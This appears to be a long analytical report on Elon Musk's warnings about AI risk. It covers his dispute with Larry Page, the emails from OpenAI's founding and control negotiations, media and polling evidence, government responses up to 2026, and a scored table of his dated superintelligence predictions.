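Musk and Page had been close. In a 2023 television interview with Tucker Carlson, Musk recalled staying at Page's house in Palo Alto and debating AI late into the night, according to The Daily Upside's *Elon*. In Isaacson's account of their quarrel, at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley, Musk argued that AI systems without safeguards might make humans irrelevant or even extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since that would be the next stage of evolution. Musk answered that human consciousness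 was precious, which Page thought was sentimental. Page accused him of favoring his own species, and Musk said he did.

Isaacson dates the party to 2013, but Musk said at the trial that the exchange took place in 2015. The earlier date would put the quarrel just before Google bought DeepMind and would explain why Musk tried to stop the sale. The later date would put it shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, which fits the story he told in court. They may have had the same argument more than once, since Isaacson writes that Musk raised the subject almost obsessively. Musk may also have merged several conversations into one.

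Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* supports Musk's account of the insult. Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that he had listened to Musk and Page argue at a party and that Page had accused Musk of being "specieist". Tegmark was an ally of Musk, who had donated to his institute, but the book came out long before Musk sued OpenAI, so Tegmark was not trying to help with the case.

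Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk, published in May 2015, seven months before OpenAI was founded, also shows that Musk was worried about Page. Over dinner, Musk told Vance that Page might be building a fleet of intelligent robots that could destroy mankind. "I'm really worried about this," he said, as quoted in BetaNews' *Elon Musk is afraid Larry Page might end up destroying the world* (2015). Clancy (2017) wrote in March that Musk was urging both Page and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, to proceed with caution. Musk evidently warned his peers, and he was complaining about Page's attitude years before he had any legal reason to.

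Musk told the jury that "Google did not seem to care about AI safety at that time," but he may have read too much into what Page said. Page does not seem to have given his own account. According to Isaacson, their argument was about whether a conscious machine would be as valuable as a conscious person. Someone could believe it would be and still want engineers to be careful, if only because a badly made AI might be neither conscious nor worth having.

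Musk also tried to keep Page from getting control of DeepMind. According to Isaacson, Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy it, and he and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, the two spent an hour in an upstairs closet on a Skype call with Demis Hassabis, and Musk told him that Page should not control the future of AI. The attempt failed, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

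No emails from the attempt have appeared among the trial exhibits, so the story depends on Isaacson's interviews. Isaacson quotes Hassabis directly on how he met Musk, so the account of the call is less likely to be only Musk's version. The attempt also fits with Musk's statement to CNBC a few months later that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on it.

Google responded to Musk's concern when Page agreed to set up a "safety council" with Musk as a member. It met once, at SpaceX, and those present included Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman. Musk decided it was a sham, and Isaacson does not give Google's account of why it never met again. Still, some of the most powerful people in the industry came to Musk's company to talk about AI safety, which is more attention than "nobody listened" suggests.

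### The emails with Altman

Isaacson writes that Musk turned to Altman after giving up on Obama. The timing supports this, but in the emails Altman makes the proposal. On May 25, 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and had concluded that it almost certainly could not. If someone was going to develop it anyway, he thought it would be better if Google did not do it first. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation."

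By June Altman planned for the lab to try to build the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement" and a foundation owning the technology. He suggested that five people govern it: Musk, himself, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In October he proposed that he and Musk start a safety board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk answered that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

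In November Musk told Altman why he would be openly involved, even if it took time away from SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed that AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". This is the best single piece of evidence that he was sincere, because he was writing privately to a partner who already agreed with him, eight years before he had an AI company of his own to promote.

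The emails also do little to support the claim that Musk's peers ignored him. Altman, the peer whose response is best documented, offered to build the lab Musk wanted. He did not need a warning by then, and the emails don't show whether Musk had persuaded him earlier or he had reached the same view by himself.

In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court papers, warned Musk that making AI research freely available might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI, and Musk answered, "Yup." According to Robertson (2026), Savitt confronted Musk with that answer at the trial because Musk had since attacked OpenAI for being closed. Musk seems to have taken the warning seriously, which makes it harder to treat OpenAI's later secrecy as a betrayal.

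### Control of OpenAI and Musk's motives

Savitt used the emails to argue that Musk cared more about owning the company than about making AI safe. According to Axios, he implied that Musk's safety concerns tended to sharpen whenever someone else was in charge. Musk maintained that he had never objected to a for-profit arm as such. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), he complained in his testimony that Altman and Brockman had let it overshadow the nonprofit to enrich themselves.

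The earliest email that Savitt relied on is weak evidence, because Musk was still comparing legal structures for the new organization. In November 2015 he wrote to Altman that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". (A C corp is an ordinary American business corporation.) He was objecting to Altman's idea of paying researchers partly in shares of Y Combinator, Altman's start-up investment firm, which Musk thought would confuse their incentives. In another email that month he suggested an independent charity, and the founders chose that form in December.

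In December 2016, Musk emailed associates at Neuralink that Google's DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because the staff felt less urgency. He later testified that he had been "simply speculating". He feared losing to DeepMind, but his motive is unclear. He would have wanted OpenAI to hurry whether he thought Google's AI would be a disaster or just wanted to beat Google.

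In 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed far more money than donors would give. They began to discuss a for-profit company and who would control it. That August Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk who later joined OpenAI's board, sent him a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They insisted that no single person have absolute control of AGI. They were willing to let Musk run the company for two or three years if he then gave up majority control, whatever happened to the other founders. "This is very annoying," Musk replied, and he told Zilis to encourage them to start a company. Around the same time his money manager, Jared Birchall, held back his quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk approved.

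The talks went on into September. One proposed division of shares gave Musk 51.2 percent and the three other founders about 11 percent each. Sutskever suggested that Musk have three board seats and the others one each, which would have produced a tie, but Musk asked for four. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 people with technical knowledge and good morals.

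Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they wanted to work with him and would give up shares and personal power to do so, but they still thought the plan could leave him with sole control of AGI. They wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator. Musk answered that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

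At the trial, Musk said that new investors would have reduced his share over time, as they had at Tesla, where he once held a majority and now owns about 15 percent. OpenAI replied that he had offered no assurance of this, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. Both sides are largely right. His email about the larger board shows that he did not invent the explanation for the trial, but intending to give up power later did not commit him to doing so. Brockman and Sutskever had asked for a binding promise, and he was annoyed that they asked, even though they had the same worry about him that he had raised publicly about powerful technology in the wrong hands.

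Some of his other decisions weakened the lab he had founded as a safer alternative to Google. In June 2017, while he was on OpenAI's board, he hired one of its best researchers, Andrej Karpathy, for Tesla. He wrote that his colleagues at OpenAI would "want to kill me" for it, but that he had no choice. That October he told a Neuralink co-founder to feel free to recruit from OpenAI too. When Savitt raised this, Musk said it was a free country.

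By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He saw only two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI or of AI work at Tesla, and he threatened to cut his involvement to almost nothing unless things changed. Isaacson writes that Musk tried to persuade Altman to fold OpenAI into Tesla. In an email to Gabe Newell, the head of the games company Valve, Musk wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to DeepMind and would try to create one through Tesla. In these messages he complains that OpenAI is too slow and short of money but does not accuse it of carelessness.

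OpenAI's "chief futurist", who was worried about Musk's plans, testified that he had questioned Musk's commitment to AI safety at a company-wide meeting and that Musk had called him a "jackass" (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*). The witness still worked for OpenAI, the defendant, so his account deserves some caution. If it is accurate, Musk dismissed a warning about AI much as he says others dismissed his.

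Savitt's theory that Musk mainly wanted control explains the 2017 negotiations well. It is less convincing for 2015, when Musk agreed to share power with four other people and gave money without receiving shares. The emails fit better with a man who was really afraid of AI and also came to believe he was the right person to be in charge of it. The two beliefs are compatible, and neither is evidence that the other was fake.

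Altman has given two different opinions of Musk's sincerity. In 2023 he told the journalist Kara Swisher that Musk was a jerk, but added, "I think he does really care." In court three years later, he said he had come to feel that Musk "didn't really care about the things I thought he cared about". He was under oath the second time, but he was also defending his company and his job. The earlier remark is more persuasive because Altman had little to gain by defending Musk's sincerity while Musk was publicly attacking OpenAI.

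## Whether the warnings were heard, believed and acted on

Journalists were writing about Musk's warnings within weeks of his speech at MIT. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in December 2014, begins by saying that comments by Musk and Hawking, along with Bostrom's new book, "have the media buzzing" about a possible threat to humanity.

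### Press coverage

Three Oxford researchers, Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, analyzed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets in 2018. Musk appeared in 12 percent of the articles, according to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly senior executives, six times as many as relied on government sources. Musk therefore appeared in roughly twice as many articles as government sources did.

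An article that mentioned Musk did not necessarily mention his warnings. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, and Musk could appear in those because he runs a company that sells cars with AI in them. The 12 percent figure shows that he was very prominent in the British debate, but not how many readers learned what he feared.

Musk was competing with coverage that was mostly friendly to AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), a study of news stories before and after the chatbot's release, reviews earlier research and finds that most of it describes the press as positive about AI overall. It also identifies as a weakness that six of the most comprehensive studies took most of their data from the *New York Times*. Much less is known about what tabloid readers were told.

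Reporting on AI's dangers has since become common. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) draws on 12,385 articles about AI risks from 105 news sites in six countries, nearly two-thirds of them American. But its search terms included facial recognition, deepfakes and driverless cars, so many of the articles may not have been about machines escaping human control.

Some of the best evidence that people heard Musk comes from Galanos, a scholar who thinks he got too much attention. In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Galanos traced the warnings of famous scientists and entrepreneurs through the press and into government policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US between 2014 and 2018. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos writes that Musk and Hawking popularized doomsday scenarios and influenced the policy debate with little or no experience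 of programming AI.

The doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) is based partly on interviews with 25 British AI specialists. Galanos complained that few specialists had taken part in the debates that shaped policy, while celebrities had, but added that governments came to treat AI as a narrow technical field. If that is right, Musk helped to get AI onto the agenda but did not decide what officials concluded about it.

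### Public worry

Americans have become more worried that AI could end humanity. In January 2023 Monmouth University (2023) repeated its April 2015 question about whether intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat worried had risen from 44 to 55 percent. The later poll had only 805 respondents and a margin of error of 5.7 points, but the change is probably too large to be sampling error.

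In Britain the rise came late and suddenly. In 2016 only 5 percent of people chose robots or AI when pollsters asked for up to three likely causes of human extinction, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). In February 2022 the figure was still 7 percent, and by the middle of 2023 it was 17 percent. (Nuclear war was far ahead, at 55 percent.)

General unease about AI in the United States followed a similar path. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in 2022, 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The figure was 52 percent in both 2023 and June 2026. The survey question covers every kind of worry about AI, and job losses have been among the main ones since 2021.

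None of these polls can isolate Musk's effect. The pollsters did not ask respondents to say who had persuaded them, and they had no comparison group of people who had never heard of him. The timing doesn't suggest that he had much effect either. British opinion barely moved in the six years after 2016, when he gave his speech to the governors, posted about North Korea and a third world war, and appeared on Rogan's podcast. It jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction in May 2023. YouGov links the jump to both events.

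Monmouth's results give another reason for doubt. People who had heard a lot about AI in the news were about as worried about extinction as people who had heard little or nothing. If news reports of warnings like Musk's were the main cause of worry, the first group should be more worried, although people who follow the news closely also see more reassurance. Many Americans were also suspicious of AI long before Musk began warning about it. In 1987, 39 percent told another polling firm that AI would do society more harm than good, compared with 42 percent in 2015. Years of hearing Musk may have made people quicker to see ChatGPT as dangerous, but nobody seems to have tested that.

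### Those who rejected the warning

About a week after Musk addressed the governors in July 2017, Mark Zuckerberg used a live Facebook broadcast to criticize people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios". Vanian (2017) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* that he called such talk "pretty irresponsible". Zuckerberg did not name Musk, but International Business Times UK's *Billionaire bun fight* quotes him as saying that anyone arguing against AI is "arguing against safer cars that aren't going to have accidents".

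Musk replied on Twitter two days later: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." Zuckerberg then wrote a post about the benefits of AI and mentioned that a Facebook paper had just won an award. Neither man addressed what the other had said. Safer cars would be a great benefit, but they are not evidence that a much more powerful system would be safe. Musk, whose own company was trying to build self-driving cars, had asked for regulation rather than a ban. But he gave no reason why Zuckerberg was wrong. His reply does support one part of his story, because he wrote at the time that he had discussed the subject with a peer.

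Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, told TechCrunch that those who called AI an existential threat, such as Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees, had in common that "they don't work in AI themselves" (quoted in AIwire, 2017). That was true of Hawking and Rees, and of Musk in that he did not work on AI as an engineer, but not of Stuart Russell or Shane Legg.

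Brooks's other, better objection was that people who build robots know "how hard it is to get anything to work at product level", according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. Robotics executives from Toyota and Amazon agreed that the technology was at far too early a stage for such fears. This is a good argument against expecting dangerous machines soon, but a much weaker answer to Musk's argument to the governors that governments must start early because rules take years to write.

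Pedro Domingos, a professor of machine learning, complained that it was Musk who would not listen. He told *Wired* that he and many colleagues had tried to "educate" Musk about which dangers were real and which imaginary, but "apparently none of it has made a dent", a remark Vanian quotes in his article on the quarrel. Domingos may have been wrong about the dangers, but his complaint is evidence that experts had considered Musk's warning and answered it.

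The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, mocked the warnings. It gives an annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. For 2015 it nominated ten supposed enemies of innovation, including campaigners against genetically modified food (ITIF, 2015). The "alarmists" about AI won with 27 percent of a public vote, according to The Independent's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*.

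ITIF (2016) had a serious reason for the joke prize. It argued that panic could discourage public and private investment in AI and so delay its benefits. The foundation's president said it was "deeply unfortunate" that Musk and Hawking had contributed to the "hand-wringing", though he added that neither was personally a Luddite. Investors have since put enormous sums into AI, so ITIF's fear looks misplaced. The prize also suggests that people were listening to the warnings.

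Disagreement continued after ChatGPT's release. In 2023 Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta (Facebook's parent company) and a winner of computing's Turing Award, called predictions of doom "preposterously ridiculous", in an article reposted by The Living Library. He was answering a group of people, not Musk in particular. By then the group sounding the alarm included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the award with LeCun, so critics could no longer reply that the people giving the warnings didn't work in AI. Researchers who share their alarm may still be a minority. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers suggests they are not concerned about that threat.

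### Those who agreed

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on priorities for AI research. Musk signed it, as did Hawking, Russell, Hinton, LeCun and the three founders of DeepMind. The signatories called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

LeCun could sign the letter and later ridicule the doomsayers without contradicting himself, because it was much milder than Musk's speeches. It mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not demons or extinction, and it did not ask for regulation. Some of the press still made it sound like one of Musk's warnings. Gizmodo Australia described it as a warning that AI might escape human control and become "an apocalyptic threat". The signatures therefore show little more than that leading researchers thought safety was worth studying in early 2015.

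The institute got closer to Musk's view two years later, at a January 2017 conference in Asilomar, California. Participants discussed a long list of proposed principles for AI and kept the 23 that at least 90 percent of them supported. One principle is that people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks with an effort that matches "their expected impact". Another is that teams building AI should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Musk sat on a panel about superintelligence at the conference with Bostrom, Russell and Demis Hassabis.

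More than a thousand AI researchers endorsed the Asilomar principles, and in 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution supporting them. This was far more agreement than Musk's story implies. But the organizers had invited people who were interested in the subject, so the 90 percent who agreed are not a fair sample of the field. The principles were also voluntary, so a laboratory could endorse them and change nothing. It is difficult to name one that slowed down because of them.

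### What Musk's money paid for

The clearest action traceable to Musk is his own $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute. The institute received nearly 300 applications from researchers competing for the money. In July 2015 it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, with help from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization that had added more than $1 million.

The largest grant, of $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a center at Oxford and Cambridge to study AI policy. Several teams, including one at Berkeley under Russell, worked on how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. Others studied how AI could explain its decisions, how to keep weapons under human control and how AI would affect the economy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded, got money to work on keeping a superintelligent system's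 goals in line with human values.

Musk's $10 million grant program put his concern into practice at a time when there was very little money for such work. Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky had not needed him to persuade them, but the other applicants may be better evidence of his influence. Nearly 300 teams wanted to do this research, though some of them may have adapted their existing work to suit a new source of funds. The sum was small compared with what he thought was at stake, and he gave almost four times as much to OpenAI, which was going to build AI as well as study its safety.

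### Governments before ChatGPT

In October 2016, seventeen months after Musk's meeting with Obama, the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report describes how machines might improve themselves until they were beyond human control, leaving people powerless at best and "extinct at worst". It adds that "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders have highlighted these fears." The passage does not name these leaders, but it probably refers to Musk, who was the most prominent executive making such statements.

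The officials had heard the warning but concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". They agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and thought it very unlikely within 20 years. They argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI and fund research on the longer-term ones.

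This was a considered answer, but it depended heavily on when general AI would arrive. A government that starts with today's problems can build the skills it will need for later ones if general AI is decades away, but it may not have the rules or inspectors in time if general AI comes much sooner. The 20-year forecast runs until 2036, and it looks much less reliable now than it did in 2016.

The report also complicates the complaint about committees that Musk made to Rogan in 2018. The White House had set up a committee on AI in May 2016, with members from more than a dozen federal departments and agencies. Its duties included monitoring AI development across industry and watching for important milestones. It was a weak version of what Musk wanted, because the officials had no power to inspect private laboratories. But he could have asked the government to strengthen it, and in the interview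 he talked as though no government had done anything of the kind.

People who had worried about superintelligence for longer than Musk were pleased with the report. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising" and noted that the White House had co-hosted a workshop on safety and control that June. The administration also held four other workshops and received 161 responses to its public request for information, so Musk was one of many possible influences. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) followed in December and was about jobs, which suggests that the administration thought jobs were the more urgent problem.

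British politicians reached a similar conclusion in April 2018, when a House of Lords committee said it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane". The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?*, written outside the committee, objected that the Lords might be missing "the existential risk in the room" and cited Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates.

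### The change in 2023

Governments took the danger much more seriously in 2023. On September 13 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader of the US Senate, held a closed forum on AI for more than 60 senators. Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and the heads of Google and Microsoft attended. Schumer said afterwards that all his guests had raised their hands when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI. Zuckerberg's position had shifted somewhat since 2017, though agreeing to "a role" committed nobody to very much. Musk told reporters that the industry needed a referee.

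The senators listened to Musk but did not create the AI regulator he wanted. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a plan that recommended spending $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense. It left it to the Senate's committees to write any rules.

Britain did more, hosting a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Musk attended, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed him on stage in London afterwards. Sunak also announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and the United States announced its own that week. The British institute has examined models with their developers' cooperation and published some of its findings, but it cannot compel developers to cooperate. It is close to the referee Musk described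 to Fridman in November 2023.

The declaration does not credit Musk, and the evidence suggests that something else moved Sunak. In remarks quoted by YouGov in June 2023, he responded to the Center for AI Safety's statement by saying that he wanted people "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this". The government's acceptance of such warnings drew criticism. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* reports that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called the summit's focus on existential risk misguided. The think tank is an affiliate of ITIF, which had given out the Luddite Award eight years earlier.

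On October 30, two days before the summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about their plans and share the results of their safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. This was the "insight" that Musk had asked for in 2017. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

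The order does not mention Musk either. Bruce Reed, the aide who oversaw Biden's AI policy, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and had been alarmed by software that imitates voices. Biden had also watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which the villain is an AI, and Reed said it gave Biden more to worry about. Musk had talked to Biden's aides that September, so he may have had some influence, but the film's influence is better documented.

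The release of ChatGPT explains the timing of government action better than anything Musk did. He had been giving much the same warning for nine years, and governments moved within a year of the release. *Creating certainty where there is none*, by Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, likewise finds that the politicization of AI has been most noticeable since then. Musk had predicted something like this in 2017, when he told the governors that he kept "sounding the alarm bell" but that people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street, because the danger seemed "so ethereal", as Space.com reported. Governments reacted to much less than that, a chatbot that could write a passable school essay.

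### How far he was ignored

Musk's complaint is strongest as a criticism of American law. As of early December 2026, Congress has not created the kind of regulator he asked for in 2017. No federal law requires companies to get a license before they train or release a powerful general-purpose model, and no federal agency has general authority to inspect their laboratories for catastrophic risks. Congress has passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI. Otherwise, federal agencies mostly rely on older laws that apply to AI when it is used in a car, a bank or a medical device.

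Musk can't say that no government regulated AI, because the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, legally obliges developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. He can't easily claim credit for it, though. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT, and lawmakers added the duties for general models after the chatbot came out.

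Few private citizens have received so much attention for a warning about a technology. Musk put his case to a president, a prime minister, a meeting of governors and most of the US Senate. Thinkers who had been making the argument for far longer had no such access until famous people, including Musk, made the subject respectable. It would be fairer to say that many people heard him, a substantial minority of experts came to share his concern for their own reasons, and his own government did not do what he asked.

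Public opinion helps to explain why the warnings were not acted on. In January 2023, 55 percent of Americans told Monmouth that they favored a federal agency to regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, which is nearly what Musk had proposed. But support in a poll does not show that voters consider an issue a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in the early summer of 2026 thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A senator therefore has little reason to fear losing an election over AI, even though many voters think it likely to cause human extinction.

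## How Musk's dated predictions about AI have turned out

In July 2026 Musk told *The Economist*, "People don't realise that what I'm saying will come to pass." According to its article *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he presents himself as a Cassandra who predicts the future better than most people and gets no credit for it. At least ten of his forecasts about AI came with a date. The table shows how the main ones stood on December 5, 2026.

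| When and where | What Musk predicted | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014, comment on Edge | Risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, ten at most | November 2019 or November 2024 | Depends on what "seriously dangerous" means |
| 2017, reply to a study | AI better than humans at everything around 2030 to 2040 | 2040 | Open |
| July 2020, *New York Times* | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | July 2025 | Wrong |
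| April 2024, Norway's wealth fund | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| October 2024, Riyadh | AI able to do anything any human can, "possibly" in a year or two | October 2026 | Missed |
| October 2024, Riyadh | AI equal to all humans combined about three years after that | 2028 or 2029 | Open |
| June 2025, Y Combinator | Superintelligence in 2025 or, "for sure", in 2026 | End of 2026 | Not met, with 26 days left |
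| January 2026, Davos | AI possibly smarter than any individual human that year | End of 2026 | Not met, with 26 days left |
| July 2026, *The Economist* | AI beyond the sum of human intelligence in about five years | About July 2031 | Open |
| July 2026, *The Economist* | Humans unlikely to be in control in ten years | July 2036 | Open |
| August 2026, X | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Open |
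| September 2026, X | AI to "beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Open |

### The deleted comment of 2014

A few weeks after Musk's speech at MIT, a comment by him appeared on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas. He wrote that AI was progressing incredibly fast and that he did not mean narrow AI, the kind that can do only one type of task. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most". The comment soon disappeared, but its text survives in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, an online discussion. Some readers there suspected a hoax until one found a news report saying it was genuine. According to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, Musk had meant the comment to stay private, which makes it good evidence of what he really expected.

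On a narrow reading, "seriously dangerous" means a general AI that its makers cannot control. The rest of the comment favors this reading, because Musk ruled out narrow AI and went on to discuss companies that believed they could stop bad "digital superintelligences" from "escaping into the Internet". This had not happened by November 2019 or November 2024, so he was wrong. One reader with a technical background in AI had correctly replied at the time that the remaining hurdles would take longer than five or ten years to overcome, and had added that nothing from DeepMind would escape onto the internet any time soon.

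On a broad reading, any serious harm involving AI would count. Another reader would have counted social unrest after bots took a tenth of all jobs, or a flood of new drugs that chemists had found with AI's help. If a single death is enough, the forecast came true within five years, when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, though the car ran on the narrow AI that Musk had excluded. The broad version was also hard to get wrong, since almost any widely used technology hurts someone within ten years.

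A reading between these two would require large-scale damage. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage set such a standard in 2025, when he predicted that AI would become capable of causing billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, one of a series of yearly collections that also score old forecasts, judged this "likely false". By that standard, the danger Musk predicted had not arrived even 11 years after his comment.

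Musk could reply that he wrote only about a *risk*. But on that reading, nothing that happened before the deadline could have proved him wrong, and the words "at most" would have no purpose.

The comment also weakens his claim that the industry did not care. In it, he wrote that the leading AI companies recognized the danger and had "taken great steps to ensure safety". The only company he named was DeepMind, which Google already owned. At the 2026 trial, he accused Google of not seeming to care.

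(One reader of the thread called Musk a Cassandra, apparently meaning an alarmist. Another had to point out that Cassandra was right.)

### When AI would overtake people

Musk's 2017 forecast may turn out to be his best. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that he was responding to a study that estimated AI would outperform humans at everything by 2060, and that he said it would happen around 2030 to 2040. Within three years he had moved the date up to 2025. In the *New York Times* interview of July 2020, also published by The Irish Times (2020), he said that working with AI at Tesla made him confident about this. He added that it did not mean "everything goes to hell", only that things would get "unstable or weird". Nobody can check that last prediction, because he did not say what would count as weird.

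Musk made his April 2024 forecast in a conversation with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk also expected AI to be smarter than all humans within five years, but in the remarks Marcus quotes, Musk said that the "total amount of sort of sentient compute" would probably exceed all humans in five years. That is a claim about the quantity of computing, and there is no agreed way to measure how much of it is sentient.

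He was still predicting late in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this forecast "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge. Musk seems to have agreed that it had failed, since he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI could be smarter than any individual human "this year", according to Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* (2026).

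Musk's June 2025 forecast is his worst, because he left himself no room for error. In April 2024 he had said "my guess" and "probably", and even a careful forecaster's guesses are sometimes wrong. In June 2025 he said superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He also defined it as being smarter than any human "at anything", so an AI that beats every mathematician but writes worse than a good novelist would not qualify. By late summer 2026 he had evidently given up on the 2026 date, since he was predicting superhuman work in every digital task by the end of 2027.

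Musk's September forecast is earlier than the one he gave in 2017, but two or three years later than the one he gave in April 2024. Marcus, who complains that Musk quietly moved the date from 2025 to 2027, is therefore closer to the truth than Mehta, who describes the forecast as another case of Musk shortening his timeline.

Musk's predicted date for AI overtaking all of humanity has also moved, from 2028 or 2029 to about 2031. In October 2024, speaking by video to an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, he said that AI that could do anything any human can do was one to two years away, and that AI that could do what all humans can do combined would follow about three years later. That put the second milestone around October 2028 or October 2029, which matches his own summary, "2029, 28", quoted in New Atlas (2024). In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that AI might exceed the sum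 of human intelligence in roughly five years, according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), which would be around July 2031.

In October 2024 Musk said the event was four to five years away, and 21 months later he said it was still about five years away. If he had kept to his earlier dates, he would have said in July 2026 that it was between two and three and a quarter years away. Exceeding all humans is a slightly higher standard than equaling them, but he also said in Riyadh that AI was getting ten times better every year, so by his own reckoning AI should not take long to get from one to the other. He had also said five years in April 2024 and at Davos, so he may use the figure to mean "soon".

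Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something new. But most of the news about AI between those two interviews was of faster progress than people had expected, which was a reason to predict an earlier date.

Musk told the Riyadh audience that the press reports when he is late but not when he is early. He mentioned Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 11 months instead of the year and a half or so he had expected. That is a reasonable complaint about coverage of his building projects, but he can speed up his own builders, not the whole field of AI. None of the AI forecasts in the table whose deadlines have passed was too cautious.

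Marcus argues, less charitably, that Musk's predictions miss in whichever direction raises his share prices. The timing sometimes fits that explanation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, pointed out that xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion when Musk spoke in Riyadh. But the prediction in the Edge comment was also too early, and Musk wrote it in private nearly nine years before he had an AI company. He has called himself "pathologically optimistic" about schedules, and that optimism explains the whole series of predictions better than salesmanship does.

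### The 10 to 20 percent chance of disaster

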